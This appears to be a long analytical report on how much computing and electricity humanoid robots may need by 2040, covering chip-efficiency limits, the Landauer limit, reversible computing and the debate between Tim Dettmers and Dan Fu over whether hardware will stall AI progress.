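The same happens with single questions. Gundlach and colleagues found that while the price of a given score fell, the cost of running the best models rose three- to 18-fold a year, because these models were bigger and reasoned at greater length. On the science exam, roughly half of the measured progress came with higher spending per question, which means much of the improvement came from using more computing.

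So far, robot makers have similarly fitted the model to the computer, so a more efficient computer leads to a bigger model. The computers' power draw has also risen, from about 62 W for an AGX Orin at full power to as much as 130 W for its successor, Thor.

The robot's battery and cooling keep an onboard computer's power from rising much further, even if all the savings go into a larger model.

No such limit applies to a robot that runs its model in a datacenter, and cost may not be a limit either. An H100 cost about $34,000 on release, according to Epoch AI. If one robot had an H100 to itself for 16 hours a day over five years, the processor would cost about $1.20 per working hour and the electricity about 10 cents. An American manual worker costs around $20 an hour. A company would probably give each robot a whole datacenter processor if that made the robots noticeably more useful and it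 could get the processors.

Language-model abilities have also moved quickly from datacenters to private computers. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If robot models follow the same path, owners will repeatedly have to choose between a low-power model with last year's abilities and a high-power model with the newest ones. Last year's abilities may be enough for a robot that only has to empty a dishwasher.

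### Three cases to 2040

The example robot's computer draws 100 W today. Its power draw in 2040 depends on how much chip efficiency improves and how much more computing the robot does. The calculation assumes that chip efficiency doubles every 2.8 years, reaching 32 times today's level after 14 years, which is within the median ceiling. It also assumes a billion robots, each with a new computer and working 16 hours a day. To reach that number by 2040, the fleet would have to double about once a year, as Forethought guesses it might.

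In the **fixed-ability** case, the robot does the same work as today's, and its computer needs 1/32 of the power, or about 3 W. If one-time software savings such as distillation also cut the computation tenfold, it needs 0.3 W.

If robots' ability grows slowly, the computing per robot doubles every three years, after subtracting any software savings. Sudhakar and colleagues assumed the same rate for cars. Computing per robot then grows 25-fold by 2040, nearly as much as efficiency, so the computer draws 79 W.

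If each robot always uses the largest model its hardware can run, a model on the robot still uses 100 W but does 32 times as much computing. If the model runs in a datacenter instead, each robot has its own processor there, which draws 1.4 kW like today's B300, and a 25 W board in its body. The robot then gets around 450 times as much computing as today's example robot.

| Case in 2040 | Computing per robot, compared with today | Power per robot | A billion robots, per year |
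|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ability, with software savings | 0.1 | 0.3 W | 2 TWh |
| Fixed ability, chip gains only | 1 | 3 W | 18 TWh |
| Slowly growing ability | 25 | 79 W | 460 TWh |
| Largest model that runs on the robot | 32 | 100 W | 580 TWh |
| Largest model on its own datacenter processor | 450 | 1,425 W | 8,300 TWh |

The lowest and highest totals differ by a factor of more than 4,000. The assumed efficiency trend matters much less. If chips improved by 40% a year instead of 28%, they would be about 111 times as efficient by 2040, which would lower the power in the first three rows by a factor of 3.5. The power in the last two rows would not change, because those robots would run larger models.

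The highest total is 29% of the electricity the world used in 2025. Demand could hardly get that high by 2040, because a billion robots would need a billion datacenter processors, and the five largest chip designers had shipped only about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. A smaller fleet would be easy to power. If the number of humanoids doubled every 21 months, there would be about 18 million in 2040, and they would use only about 150 TWh a year even if each had a datacenter processor.

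The case in which ability grows slowly is the least stable, because it depends on the difference between two fast growth rates. If the computing per robot doubled every two years instead of three, the computer would draw 400 W, too much for the example robot's body. Designers would then have to move the model off the robot or accept slower progress.

If robots' abilities stayed fixed as chips improved, computing would use almost none of a robot's energy. The example robot would run for nearly ten hours on a charge instead of 6.7, but the fleet's total electricity use, including movement, would fall by only a third, from about 1,750 to 1,190 TWh a year. After that, lighter limbs and better motors would save far more energy than better chips.

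A real fleet would probably be a mixture. The ability of many household robots could stay nearly fixed, since people may not pay for a smarter robot once theirs cleans reliably. Robots in surgery, repair or construction would have more reason to use the largest model available. In a fleet of a billion robots, if a tenth had a datacenter processor each and the rest kept today's ability, the fleet's computing would use about 850 TWh a year, with that tenth using 98% of it.

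## How much room chips have left

The cases to 2040 assume that chips become 32 times as efficient in 14 years. Whether that is possible depends on where a chip's energy goes and how much of it engineers can save.

### Why smaller transistors used to save power

A chip computes by charging and discharging its transistors and the wires between them. Each cycle of charging and discharging turns this much energy into heat:

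energy = C × V²

C is the capacitance, the amount of charge the part holds per volt, and V is the supply voltage.

Until the mid-2000s, each generation of chips made transistors about 30% shorter and narrower and lowered the voltage by the same proportion. The capacitance fell to 0.7 of its old value and the square of the voltage to 0.49, so each switch took about a third of the energy. The transistors also switched 1.4 times as fast, so each one drew about half as much power. Twice as many fitted in the same area, so the chip used no more power. Engineers call this *Dennard scaling*, after Robert Dennard, who described it with colleagues at IBM in 1974.

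Dennard scaling, in which voltage and power fell as transistors shrank, ended because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is switched off. At room temperature, the heat of the electrons limits the drop in leakage to a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts between the "off" and "on" voltages. Lowering a chip's operating voltage narrows this gap, and each 60 millivolts lost can raise the leakage up to tenfold.

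The old scaling rules failed from the 90-nanometre generation onwards, according to *Prospects for Computing Beyond CMOS*. Clock speeds have been flat since 2004, Constantin notes in *The Transistor Cliff*. Supercomputers were affected later. In their talk *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, Frank and Edwards (2023) calculated that average supercomputer performance grew about 460-fold per decade before 2013 and only 28-fold per decade afterwards.

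### What a new generation brings now

TSMC plans to start volume production of its A14 process in 2028. Compared with N2, its 2-nanometre process, A14 should use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed, or run 10% to 15% faster at the same power. It should also fit about 20% more transistors into the same area, whereas a new generation used to double the number. *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026) gives the latest figure, a 23% power saving over N2P, an improved version of N2.

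Process versions released between full generations bring smaller improvements. TSMC (2026) says its N2U process, due in 2028, will use 8% to 10% less power than N2P but fit only 2% to 3% more logic into the same area. A13, due in 2029, will shrink A14 designs by 6%. TSMC also plans N2A, a version of its 2-nanometre process for cars and similarly demanding machines such as humanoid robots. N2A should be 15% to 20% faster than its 3-nanometre equivalent at the same power.

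TSMC's processes should become 4.2 times as power-efficient from N7 in 2018 to A14 in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14*. That matches four generations that each cut power by 30%. At this rate, efficiency grows about 15% a year and doubles every 4.8 years.

AI chips have improved about twice as fast as that, so better manufacturing accounts for only a little over half of their progress. The rest comes from better designs, which get more useful arithmetic out of the same transistors. Frank and Edwards found a similar split in supercomputers. Between 1997 and 2022, the leading machines became about 42,000 times as efficient. Better transistors contributed a factor of 200 and better design a factor of 208.

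Two more chip generations, each cutting power by 30%, would reduce the power a robot's chips need for today's work from 100 W to 49 W, before any improvement in design.

### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, which every ordinary computer does constantly. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and puts out one, so you can't always work out the inputs from the output.

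The minimum follows from the definition of entropy, which measures how many states a system could be in. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states. After erasure it has one, and its entropy has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Adding entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes an amount of heat equal to T times the entropy, so the minimum heat per erased bit is:

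E = kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

This is the *Landauer limit* at room temperature, 300 kelvin. A new invention seems unlikely to get round it, because it depends on hardly anything about the device. The physicist Jess Riedel describes it as little more than a rewriting of the definition of temperature (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020).

Current chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit. An H100 uses about 0.7 trillionths of a joule for each 16-bit operation, enough to erase 250 million bits at that limit.

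Random heat would also constantly flip the bits in a chip that stored them with so little energy. The chance that heat pushes a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT). An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second. If each transistor could fail once per tick, the chip would need a barrier of about 65 kT to keep the expected number of errors over five years down to one. That is 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or 94 times the Landauer limit. An ordinary chip turns this energy into heat at each switch.

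### From one switch to a ceiling for chips

Ho and colleagues estimate that today's transistor technology can reach at most about 200 times the H100's efficiency. They calculated the energy per operation in three parts, for operations on 4-bit numbers.

**Switching.** The energy transistors use per operation is the energy per switch times the number of switches. For the energy per switch, they used a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, which includes the reliability figure above. For the number of switches, they started from a published 4-bit multiplier that needs about 300 transistors. Typically only a tenth of a chip's transistors switch at any moment, so the lower figure is 30 switches. A real chip also needs circuits to control the multiplier, perhaps with ten times as many transistors, so the upper figure is 3,000. Together, the two ranges allow 3.3 × 10¹⁴ to 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per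 joule.

**Wiring.** Every switch also has to charge a wire. The energy for this is:

capacitance per metre × length of wire × number of wires × voltage²

Wires have become a larger share of the total because shrinking a transistor lowers its capacitance, while the capacitance of a metre of wire is about the same as it was 20 years ago. Ho and colleagues assumed that the capacitance per metre could fall by up to a factor of ten, and that the wire per transistor could shrink from about 240 nanometres to between 12.5 and 190. They also assumed that the voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6. These assumptions give a range of about 2 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. The paper's summary gives the upper end as 1.3 × 10¹⁸, apparently a slip, because the section on leakage uses the larger figure.

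**Leakage.** With an older type of transistor, leakage in a chip as large as the H100 would waste 520 W, nearly as much as the whole processor draws. In the early 2000s, industry forecasters expected leakage to overtake all other uses of power. Chip makers then adopted FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin that the gate wraps around on three sides. With these, leakage in the same chip could be as low as about a hundredth of a watt, so Ho and colleagues left it out of the final sum.

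With every input at the middle of its range, switching and wiring each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, which would allow roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. The researchers instead drew the inputs at random many times and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. This is lower because in most draws either switching or wiring uses a lot of energy, and every operation needs both.

To compare this with the H100's 16-bit efficiency of 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, Ho and colleagues divided it by 16, reasoning that a 16-bit multiplier needs 16 times as many gates as a 4-bit one. The result is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency.

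Chips have an estimated 50- to 1,000-fold room for improvement. This range covers only about one standard deviation either side of the central estimate. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one-in-six chance that progress stops before the bottom of this range, and the same chance that it continues past the top.

### The gap for today's chips

Thor performs 258 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 130 W, or about 2 trillion per joule. The central estimate is about 150 times higher. If datacenter processors have become nearly 30% more efficient each year since the H100 appeared in 2022, the central estimate is about 75 times higher than the best of them now achieve.

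The gap is much wider for 4-bit numbers, where the ceiling is about 590 times Thor's peak of 8 trillion operations per joule. It is wider because a 4-bit operation on Thor takes a quarter of the energy of a 16-bit one, while Ho and colleagues assume it could take a sixteenth. Closing the whole gap would mean removing nearly everything on the chip that surrounds the small multipliers, so a 75- to 150-fold gain is a safer figure for planning.

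A 200-fold gain takes 7.6 doublings. This would take 21 years at the 2.8-year doubling time of car computers, or 12 years at the old 1.6-year rate of Koomey's law. From today's chips, a gain of 75- to 150-fold would take 17 to 20 years at the slower rate.

The two GB200 processors that run DreamZero in real time draw about 2.4 kW. Chips 200 times as efficient would do the same work on 12 W, and chips 75 to 150 times as efficient on 16 to 32 W. To fit within the example robot's 100 W, chips need to become only 24 times as efficient, which takes about 13 years at the slower rate. If the ceiling on efficiency is at the low end of the researchers' range, running the model would take roughly 65 to 135 W, about what a Thor draws at full power.

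Ho and colleagues counted only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits, but a robot's chip also has to fetch the model from memory. By their figures, fetching takes about 5 trillionths of a joule per bit, so fetching one 8-bit parameter takes as much energy as the H100's arithmetic circuits use for about 270 operations at 16-bit precision. One run of π0.7 on Thor takes about 2.1 joules for arithmetic and 0.33 joules for fetching. If arithmetic became 200 times as efficient and fetching stayed the same, a run would still take 0.34 joules, only a sevenfold improvement. To improve efficiency much further, chip makers would have to bring the memory closer to the arithmetic circuits.

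### Less hopeful roadmaps

The chip industry publishes its forecasts in the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems. Frank and Edwards (2025), in *Industry perspective*, report that the industry's public roadmaps show the efficiency of logic gates only about doubling over the next dozen years. That would be roughly equivalent to two more TSMC chip generations, compared with four in the last ten years.

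Michael Frank works for Vaire, a London company developing a rival kind of chip, so he benefits if people believe ordinary chips have little room left to improve. However, the forecast comes from the industry's own roadmap, and he gave the same figure in *Continued Efficiency Scaling of General Digital Compute via Reversible Computing* (Frank, 2022), when he was at Sandia, a US government laboratory. In the 2023 talk, Frank and Edwards added that after the roadmap's twofold gain, perhaps another factor of four remains before heat makes the gates unreliable, which would bring the total gain to eightfold.

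Putting the roadmap's figures into Ho and colleagues' wiring formula reproduces most of the difference between the eightfold and 200-fold limits. The table shows how much less energy each wire would use than today.

| Assumptions | Voltage | Wire per transistor | Capacitance per cm | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.7 V | 240 nm | 2 pF | 1 |
| Roadmap for 2037 | 0.6 V | 190 nm | 2 pF | 1.7 |
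| Middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges | 0.24 V | 49 nm | 0.6 pF | about 130 |
| Best case in their ranges | 0.1 V | 12.5 nm | 0.2 pF | about 9,400 |

The roadmap describes what companies expect to manufacture by 2037, while Ho and colleagues ask what might eventually be possible. Their assumption that capacitance will improve is the hardest to believe, since it hasn't improved in one to two decades and the roadmap projects no change for another 15 years. Without that assumption, their middle case gives about a 40-fold improvement.

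Voltage makes the largest difference in the middle case. Some researchers find that circuits use the least energy at about 0.2 volts, while others think 0.5 volts is the practical minimum because transistors at lower voltages can't carry enough current to switch quickly. Slower circuits need more silicon to do the same work in the same time. Using more silicon to save energy could suit a robot, which has limited power and cooling, as long as the silicon is affordable.

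Earlier predictions of when transistors would stop improving are a reason for caution about dates. *Reversible Computing* (Frank, 2004) suggested that leakage might stop them from improving in four to eight years, at a switching energy of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. By Frank and Edwards's later figures, the best transistors reached that energy in about 2022, about 18 years after the prediction, and the roadmap now projects somewhat lower energies.

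If the roadmap is right about gates and improvements in chip design keep adding 12% a year to efficiency, roughly their recent contribution, chips would be 11 times as efficient by 2040 instead of 32 times. A robot with fixed abilities would need 9 W for its computer instead of 3 W, which hardly matters. The robot whose computing doubles every three years would need 230 W instead of 79 W, more than its whole body uses for movement. DreamZero's two processors would still draw more than 200 W.

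### Reversible computing

All these limits assume that a chip turns the energy of each switch into heat, but physics doesn't require it to. A *reversible* computer would recover most of that energy and reuse it.

The first step is to charge the transistors slowly. Connecting one suddenly to the full voltage wastes as much energy as it stores. If the voltage rises gradually, little energy is lost on the way. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) gives the formula:

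loss = (2RC / T) × loss with sudden charging

R is the resistance of the path, C the capacitance, and T the time the voltage takes to rise. If T is 20 times RC, the loss falls to a tenth. Engineers call this slow charging *adiabatic* switching.

The second step is to get the charge back out. The circuit can do this gradually only if it still has the information that determined where the charge went, so it has to keep its inputs or be able to work backwards to them. *RENESIS* (2026) explains that a circuit that discards them loses the full switching energy, which is far more than the Landauer limit. Keeping the inputs requires extra wires and produces unwanted leftover results, which take further steps to undo.

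Reversible chips are slow, but they suit AI because many chips can share its arithmetic. Ten chips each running at a tenth of the speed do the same work as one at full speed, with about a tenth of the heat. Quanta Magazine (2025) adds that slow chips need less cooling, so designers could pack them closer together.

Frank and Edwards calculated that, with ordinary transistors and a power density of 0.18 W per square centimetre, a chip with adiabatic switching could do up to 21 times as much work as a conventional one for the same energy. Such a chip could do the work of the example robot's 100 W computer on about 5 W, but it would need 26 square centimetres of silicon, between six and seven times the area of the robot chip expected in 2030. Supplying a billion robots would take nearly five years of the world's 2026 capacity for advanced wafers. Lower voltages and still slower chips could in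 theory raise the gain to nearly 400-fold, beyond which leakage cancels the savings.

Chips built so far have shown far smaller gains. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Vaire's test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. An ordinary process generation saves at least as much. Frank says Ice River is the first physical chip to combine reversible logic with an onboard power supply that recovers the energy. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adding circuit, which is the same 30% saving, and 1.77 for a simple set of capacitors, a 43% saving. The second figure is probably the basis for the company's statement, reported by Kahn (2025), that its approach could halve the electricity used for many computations.

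Vaire's Ice River chip uses an old 22-nanometre process and contains only simple adders and shift registers, which pass bits along a line. Co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had put most of its effort into the power supply and would aim for competitive speed, power and size with a second chip.

Nobody has yet shown that a reversible chip can save much energy running a neural network once the extra circuits are counted. In the mid-1990s, careful studies found that reversible circuits built from ordinary transistors had no advantage over conventional low-power ones, according to *Prospects for Computing Beyond CMOS*. Frank and Edwards argue that newer designs avoid the main losses of older ones, such as those from diodes in the charging path. But their resonator, which recycles the energy, reached its high efficiency in a simulation with a simplified load. Engineers would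 also have to spread its signal evenly across a large chip and write new design software. Vaire says its team believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years. Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University who calls the chip "quite exciting", told Science News that the technology will take a long time to become mainstream.

Superconducting circuits may offer larger savings. Researchers at Yokohama National University have built working reversible superconducting chips, and Sandia National Laboratories (2022) reports simulations in which the energy lost multiplied by the delay is more than 1,000 times lower than in the best chips on the roadmap. This product would still be lower even if cooling multiplied the energy by 1,000. But the circuits work at about 4 kelvin, so they could hardly go inside a robot, though they could serve robots from a datacenter.

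### Six orders of magnitude

In their Forethought note, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill take their figure for present chip technology from Ho and colleagues, rounding the 200-fold gain to two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They estimate that chips near the Landauer limit could be about six orders of magnitude better than today's.

Davidson and colleagues calculate that one joule can erase 3 × 10²⁰ bits at the Landauer limit. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it loses eight bits, which they round up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. That gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. They estimate that today's chips perform 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves room for about a three-million-fold improvement.

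Ten erasures are too few for an ordinary circuit. An 8-bit multiplier built on the same pattern as Ho and colleagues' 4-bit one has 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders. Each adder has two outputs, so the circuit produces 176 intermediate and final bits, and a conventional chip overwrites all of them at the next operation. The chip also has to use far more energy per bit than the Landauer limit to keep heat from causing errors. The table shows how these two corrections change the estimate.

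| Assumptions for an 8-bit operation | Operations per joule | Gain over 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 erasures at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 million |
| 176 erasures at the Landauer limit | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 200,000 |
| 176 erasures at 94 times the limit, for reliability | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,100 |
| Ho and colleagues' estimate, including wires | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 120 |

Davidson and colleagues describe their figure as a limit for non-reversible computing, but a chip could approach it only by using reversible methods to undo its intermediate steps and recover most of its switching energy. For a fully reversible chip, however, ten erasures may be too high an estimate. A neural network mostly multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. If the chip keeps the two numbers, it can undo this step by subtracting their product, so the step needn't erase anything.

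The estimate of six orders of magnitude is best read as the distance to a physical limit that no known chip design could reach. At that limit, the work of DreamZero's two processors would take about two milliwatts.

### Is the brain near the limit?

The human brain, a natural comparison for a robot's computer, runs on about 20 W. In the essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is close to the practical limit of energy efficiency. He reasons that hardware progress would therefore run out soon after machines matched the brain, whereas if the brain were six orders of magnitude from the limit, hardware could keep improving by about that much.

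Cannell gives three reasons why the Landauer limit is the wrong standard:

- A reliable bit needs about 50 times the Landauer energy.
- Synapses multiply signals by using varying strengths instead of zeros and ones. Doing this as precisely as an 8-bit number takes many particles, to average out the noise, and about 10⁻¹⁵ joules.
- Most of the energy goes into sending signals along wires or nerve fibres, which lose it as heat.

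*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each of these. A computer can recover most of the energy that makes a bit reliable instead of turning it into heat. It can multiply digitally, which has a minimum energy of under 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, about 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. Moving information has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

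In the comments, Cannell replied that the claim concerned only conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed that it should always carry that qualification. This settles most of the argument about physics. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone will engineer practical computers that recover their energy or send signals without losing it.

Cannell's claim is open to doubt even for conventional computers. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert expects neurons to be very far from the theoretical limits, because each uses complicated machinery to send a single bit down its fibre. Cannell's figure of 10⁻¹⁵ joules is also close to Ho and colleagues' central estimate for an 8-bit operation, wires included. Frank and Edwards divide 20 W by roughly 700 trillion synaptic signals a second to get a much higher figure for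 the brain's actual use, about 29 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per signal.

The next table compares these limits by the power needed for 10¹⁵ operations per second, Carlsmith's estimate for matching the brain. It assumes that improvements in gates carry over to the whole chip and leaves out memory.

| Limit | 8-bit operations per joule | Power for 10¹⁵ per second |
|---|---|---|
| Thor today | 4 × 10¹² | 250 W |
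| Gates twice as efficient, as on the roadmap | 8 × 10¹² | 125 W |
| Gates eight times as efficient, where heat causes errors | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 31 W |
| The brain, counting each synaptic signal as one operation | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 29 W |
| Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 0.85 W |
| Forethought's estimate near the Landauer limit | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.03 mW |

Frank and Edwards noticed that their efficiency limit for conventional chips is close to the efficiency of the brain, and wondered whether this was a coincidence. If they and Cannell are right, conventional chips will never be much more efficient than brains.

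That would still be good enough for a humanoid. With a 31 W computer, the example robot would run for 8.7 hours on a charge, up from 6.7 now. Even the roadmap's 125 W is within Thor's current power range. The brain shows that human intelligence can fit in a human-sized body and run on 20 W.

The dispute matters more for small robots. The 30-gram drone in the earlier example needs 8 W to hover, so it could not lift and power a 31 W computer. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the same computing would take 0.85 W and shorten the drone's flight from 7.5 minutes to 6.8, if the chip and its memory were light enough. The microscopic robots powered by light could not do this computing even near the Landauer limit, because they collect only 0.0001 milliwatts, about 300 times too little.

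## Testing forecasts that hardware will or will not stop AI

Some writers expect hardware to stop AI within a few years, while others see decades of room for progress. They often have different limits in mind, so four questions help judge any such forecast.

- Which limit does it concern? Battery energy, chip efficiency and chip prices are separate limits, and a shortage of training data isn't a hardware limit at all.
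- Does it concern one robot or a fleet? *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers a case in which each remote-controlled robot needs 10,000 high-end graphics processors. With H100s at 700 W, one robot would need 7 megawatts, which a single datacenter could supply. A million would need twice as much electricity as the world now uses.
- By what date? Nobody can ever show that a forecast of a slowdown "eventually" was wrong.
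- Against what growth in efficiency? Rising demand for computing raises energy use only if it outpaces efficiency.

### The case that hardware progress is over

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers (2025) argued that digital computing is close to its physical limits. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do whatever people can. Dettmers's definition includes physical work, so it also covers robots.

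Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, is an expert on running models with small number formats. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) describes leaving that field in 2024, partly because efficiency research was bringing smaller and smaller gains.

A chip can only use numbers that have reached its arithmetic circuits. Smaller transistors keep reducing the resources needed for arithmetic, but Dettmers says the resources needed to move data fall much more slowly and grow with the square of the distance. A chip's large caches are slower than its small ones, though both use the same technology, because the data has farther to travel. Chip makers could easily add more arithmetic circuits, but these would sit idle until data arrived.

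Energy figures in Hennessy's Stanford talk *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* support this. Reading from memory outside the chip takes roughly 1,200 to 2,400 times as much energy as one 16-bit multiplication. The figures date from 2016, and each read fetches several numbers at once, but the gap is still very large.

Dettmers also thinks graphics processors reached their best performance for the money around 2018 and have since gained only from one-off features. These were 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores (circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers), high-bandwidth memory, hardware that moves data in the background, and finally 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. In his view, any further change of number format would save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse. He expects improvements in linking the processors in a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

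The end of chip progress matters to Dettmers because "linear progress needs exponential resources". Suppose each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computing as the last. Every step costs the same if computing becomes ten times cheaper between steps, but if the price stays the same, a $1 billion step is followed by steps costing $10 billion and $100 billion. Dettmers concluded that AI companies had one year of scaling left, maybe two, before further growth became physically infeasible.

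Dettmers expects little from robots for different reasons. Like language models, robots need exponentially more data to keep improving, and data from the physical world is expensive to collect. Factories already have specialised machines that a general-purpose robot can't match. Dettmers considers most of the remaining jobs, such as sewing sleeves onto T-shirts or unloading a dishwasher, hardly worth automating.

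### Separating the claims

The table applies the four questions to each of these claims.

| Claim | Limit | One robot or a fleet | Date | Chip progress assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving data costs more than computing | Chip speed and energy | Both | None | Arithmetic improves faster than memory |
| Graphics processors no longer improve | Performance per dollar | Mostly a fleet | From about 2018 | Only one-off gains, now used up |
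| Rack-level gains run out | Datacenter efficiency | A fleet that offloads | 2026 or 2027 | Almost none |
| Scaling ends | Cost of training | Neither | December 2026 or 2027 | Almost none |
| Robots will matter little | Data and demand | A fleet | None | Not relevant |

Even if all the hardware claims were true, the number of robots could still be large. If chips had stopped improving in December 2025, the example robot could still run today's smaller models on 100 W, and the computers in a billion such robots would need only about 2% of the world's electricity. The halt would mainly limit how capable each robot could become. Better software could help, but robots that needed a model like DreamZero would probably have to rely on a datacenter.

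The claim about moving data is correct, but its importance depends on how often the chip reuses the data it fetches. π0.7's main network applies each parameter it fetches to about 1,000 tokens at a time, so fetching takes only about 14% of the energy of a run on Thor. The claim is a serious objection for a model that writes one token at a time.

The point about robot data is also strong, since no chip can make up for missing data. General language models may reduce the need for such data, at least in the planning layer, though a robot whose model plans well may still grip a glass too hard or too loosely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) describes an early version of a test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75, and Artificial Analysis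 is already adding harder tasks.

The claims about demand are the weakest part of the essay. Dettmers calls physical work the largest sector of the economy, yet treats most of what robots can't do as not worth automating. The dishwasher example covers only one chore. Saving two minutes a day adds up to about 12 hours a year. At $20 an hour, that is worth some $240, which would never pay for a $20,000 humanoid. But a robot that did an hour of assorted chores a day would save $7,300 a year and pay for itself in under three years. A reader commenting on the essay suggested another valuable use, caring for elderly people and people with dementia.

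### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu replied a week later. Fu leads the kernels team at Together AI, which sells computing for AI. *Kernels* are the low-level programs that run on AI chips. According to Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), Fu argued that today's systems are nowhere near the limits of the chips they already use. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and inference often less than 10%.

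If chip utilization during training rose from 20% to 50%, the same chips would do 2.5 times as much work. Even 100% utilization would bring only a fivefold gain, equal to about six years of chip progress at 30% a year. A company can make that gain only once, like the other one-off improvements Dettmers describes.

The data movement that worries Dettmers partly explains the low figure for inference. An H100 needs about 300 tokens per pass to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. A language model writing one token at a time for each of ten users handles ten per pass, so even perfect software could use only about 3% of the chip's arithmetic speed. Serving more users at once would raise that share, but a single robot running its own model can't do this.

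Some of the waste does come from poor software, as Fu says. On a Thor, π0.5 ran seven times as fast with specialised software and 4-bit numbers as with standard software. Robot makers that haven't yet tuned their models can therefore make them run much faster without a new chip.

Fu's other main point is that models lag behind hardware. The models people were using in December 2025 had trained on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest processors had hardly begun to contribute. This answers Dettmers's complaint that scaling had brought unimpressive gains in 2025 well, because those gains were weak evidence about the newest chips. It also weakens the forecast that scaling would soon end. But it doesn't show that later chips will be better, and neither of Fu's main points addresses the cost of robot data or the demand for robots.

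The two also disagree about 4-bit numbers. Dettmers counts them as the last of the one-off features, while Fu sees training in 4 bits as a gain still to come. In the post *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, Nvidia researchers Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that the format was until recently good only for storing models, but now works on Nvidia's newer chips for training, inference and generating long videos, at close to 16-bit accuracy. Both views hold up fairly well, since chip makers may have no smaller format worth adding, but software took time to make full use of this one. The video result matters for robots that run world action models.

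Dettmers and Fu mostly agree that AI is useful. In January, on the MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both recommended AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Fu said agents could already handle kernels, some of the hardest code to write. Dettmers had written that month that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. The title *Why AGI Will Not Happen* is therefore not a forecast that AI will stay unimportant.

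### What happened in 2026

Dettmers's claim that graphics processors have gained only from one-off features since 2018 doesn't fit the measurements. At 16 bits, Nvidia's B200 is about three times as energy-efficient as the A100, which already had Tensor Cores and high-bandwidth memory, so most of the features he lists can't explain the difference. Dettmers was writing about cost, not energy, but Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has also risen, by 49% a year since 2023. Smaller number formats may explain some of that rise.

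Dettmers also predicted that no later generation would bring a significant improvement. Testing this will take several years of measurements on the chips that follow the B200.

AI models kept improving. METR, a non-profit that evaluates them, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, in the hours a skilled person would need. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives about five hours for the best model measured by mid-January, a month after Dettmers's essay. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models reached up to 27 hours and that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

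The two figures come from different sets of tasks, and long tasks are hard to measure. Cotra notes that the 12-hour estimate for one model had a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours. Even so, nothing in the data looks like a plateau.

Progress was uneven. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A robot's work is often harder to check, so progress on 27-hour programming tasks is weak evidence about robots' progress at housework.

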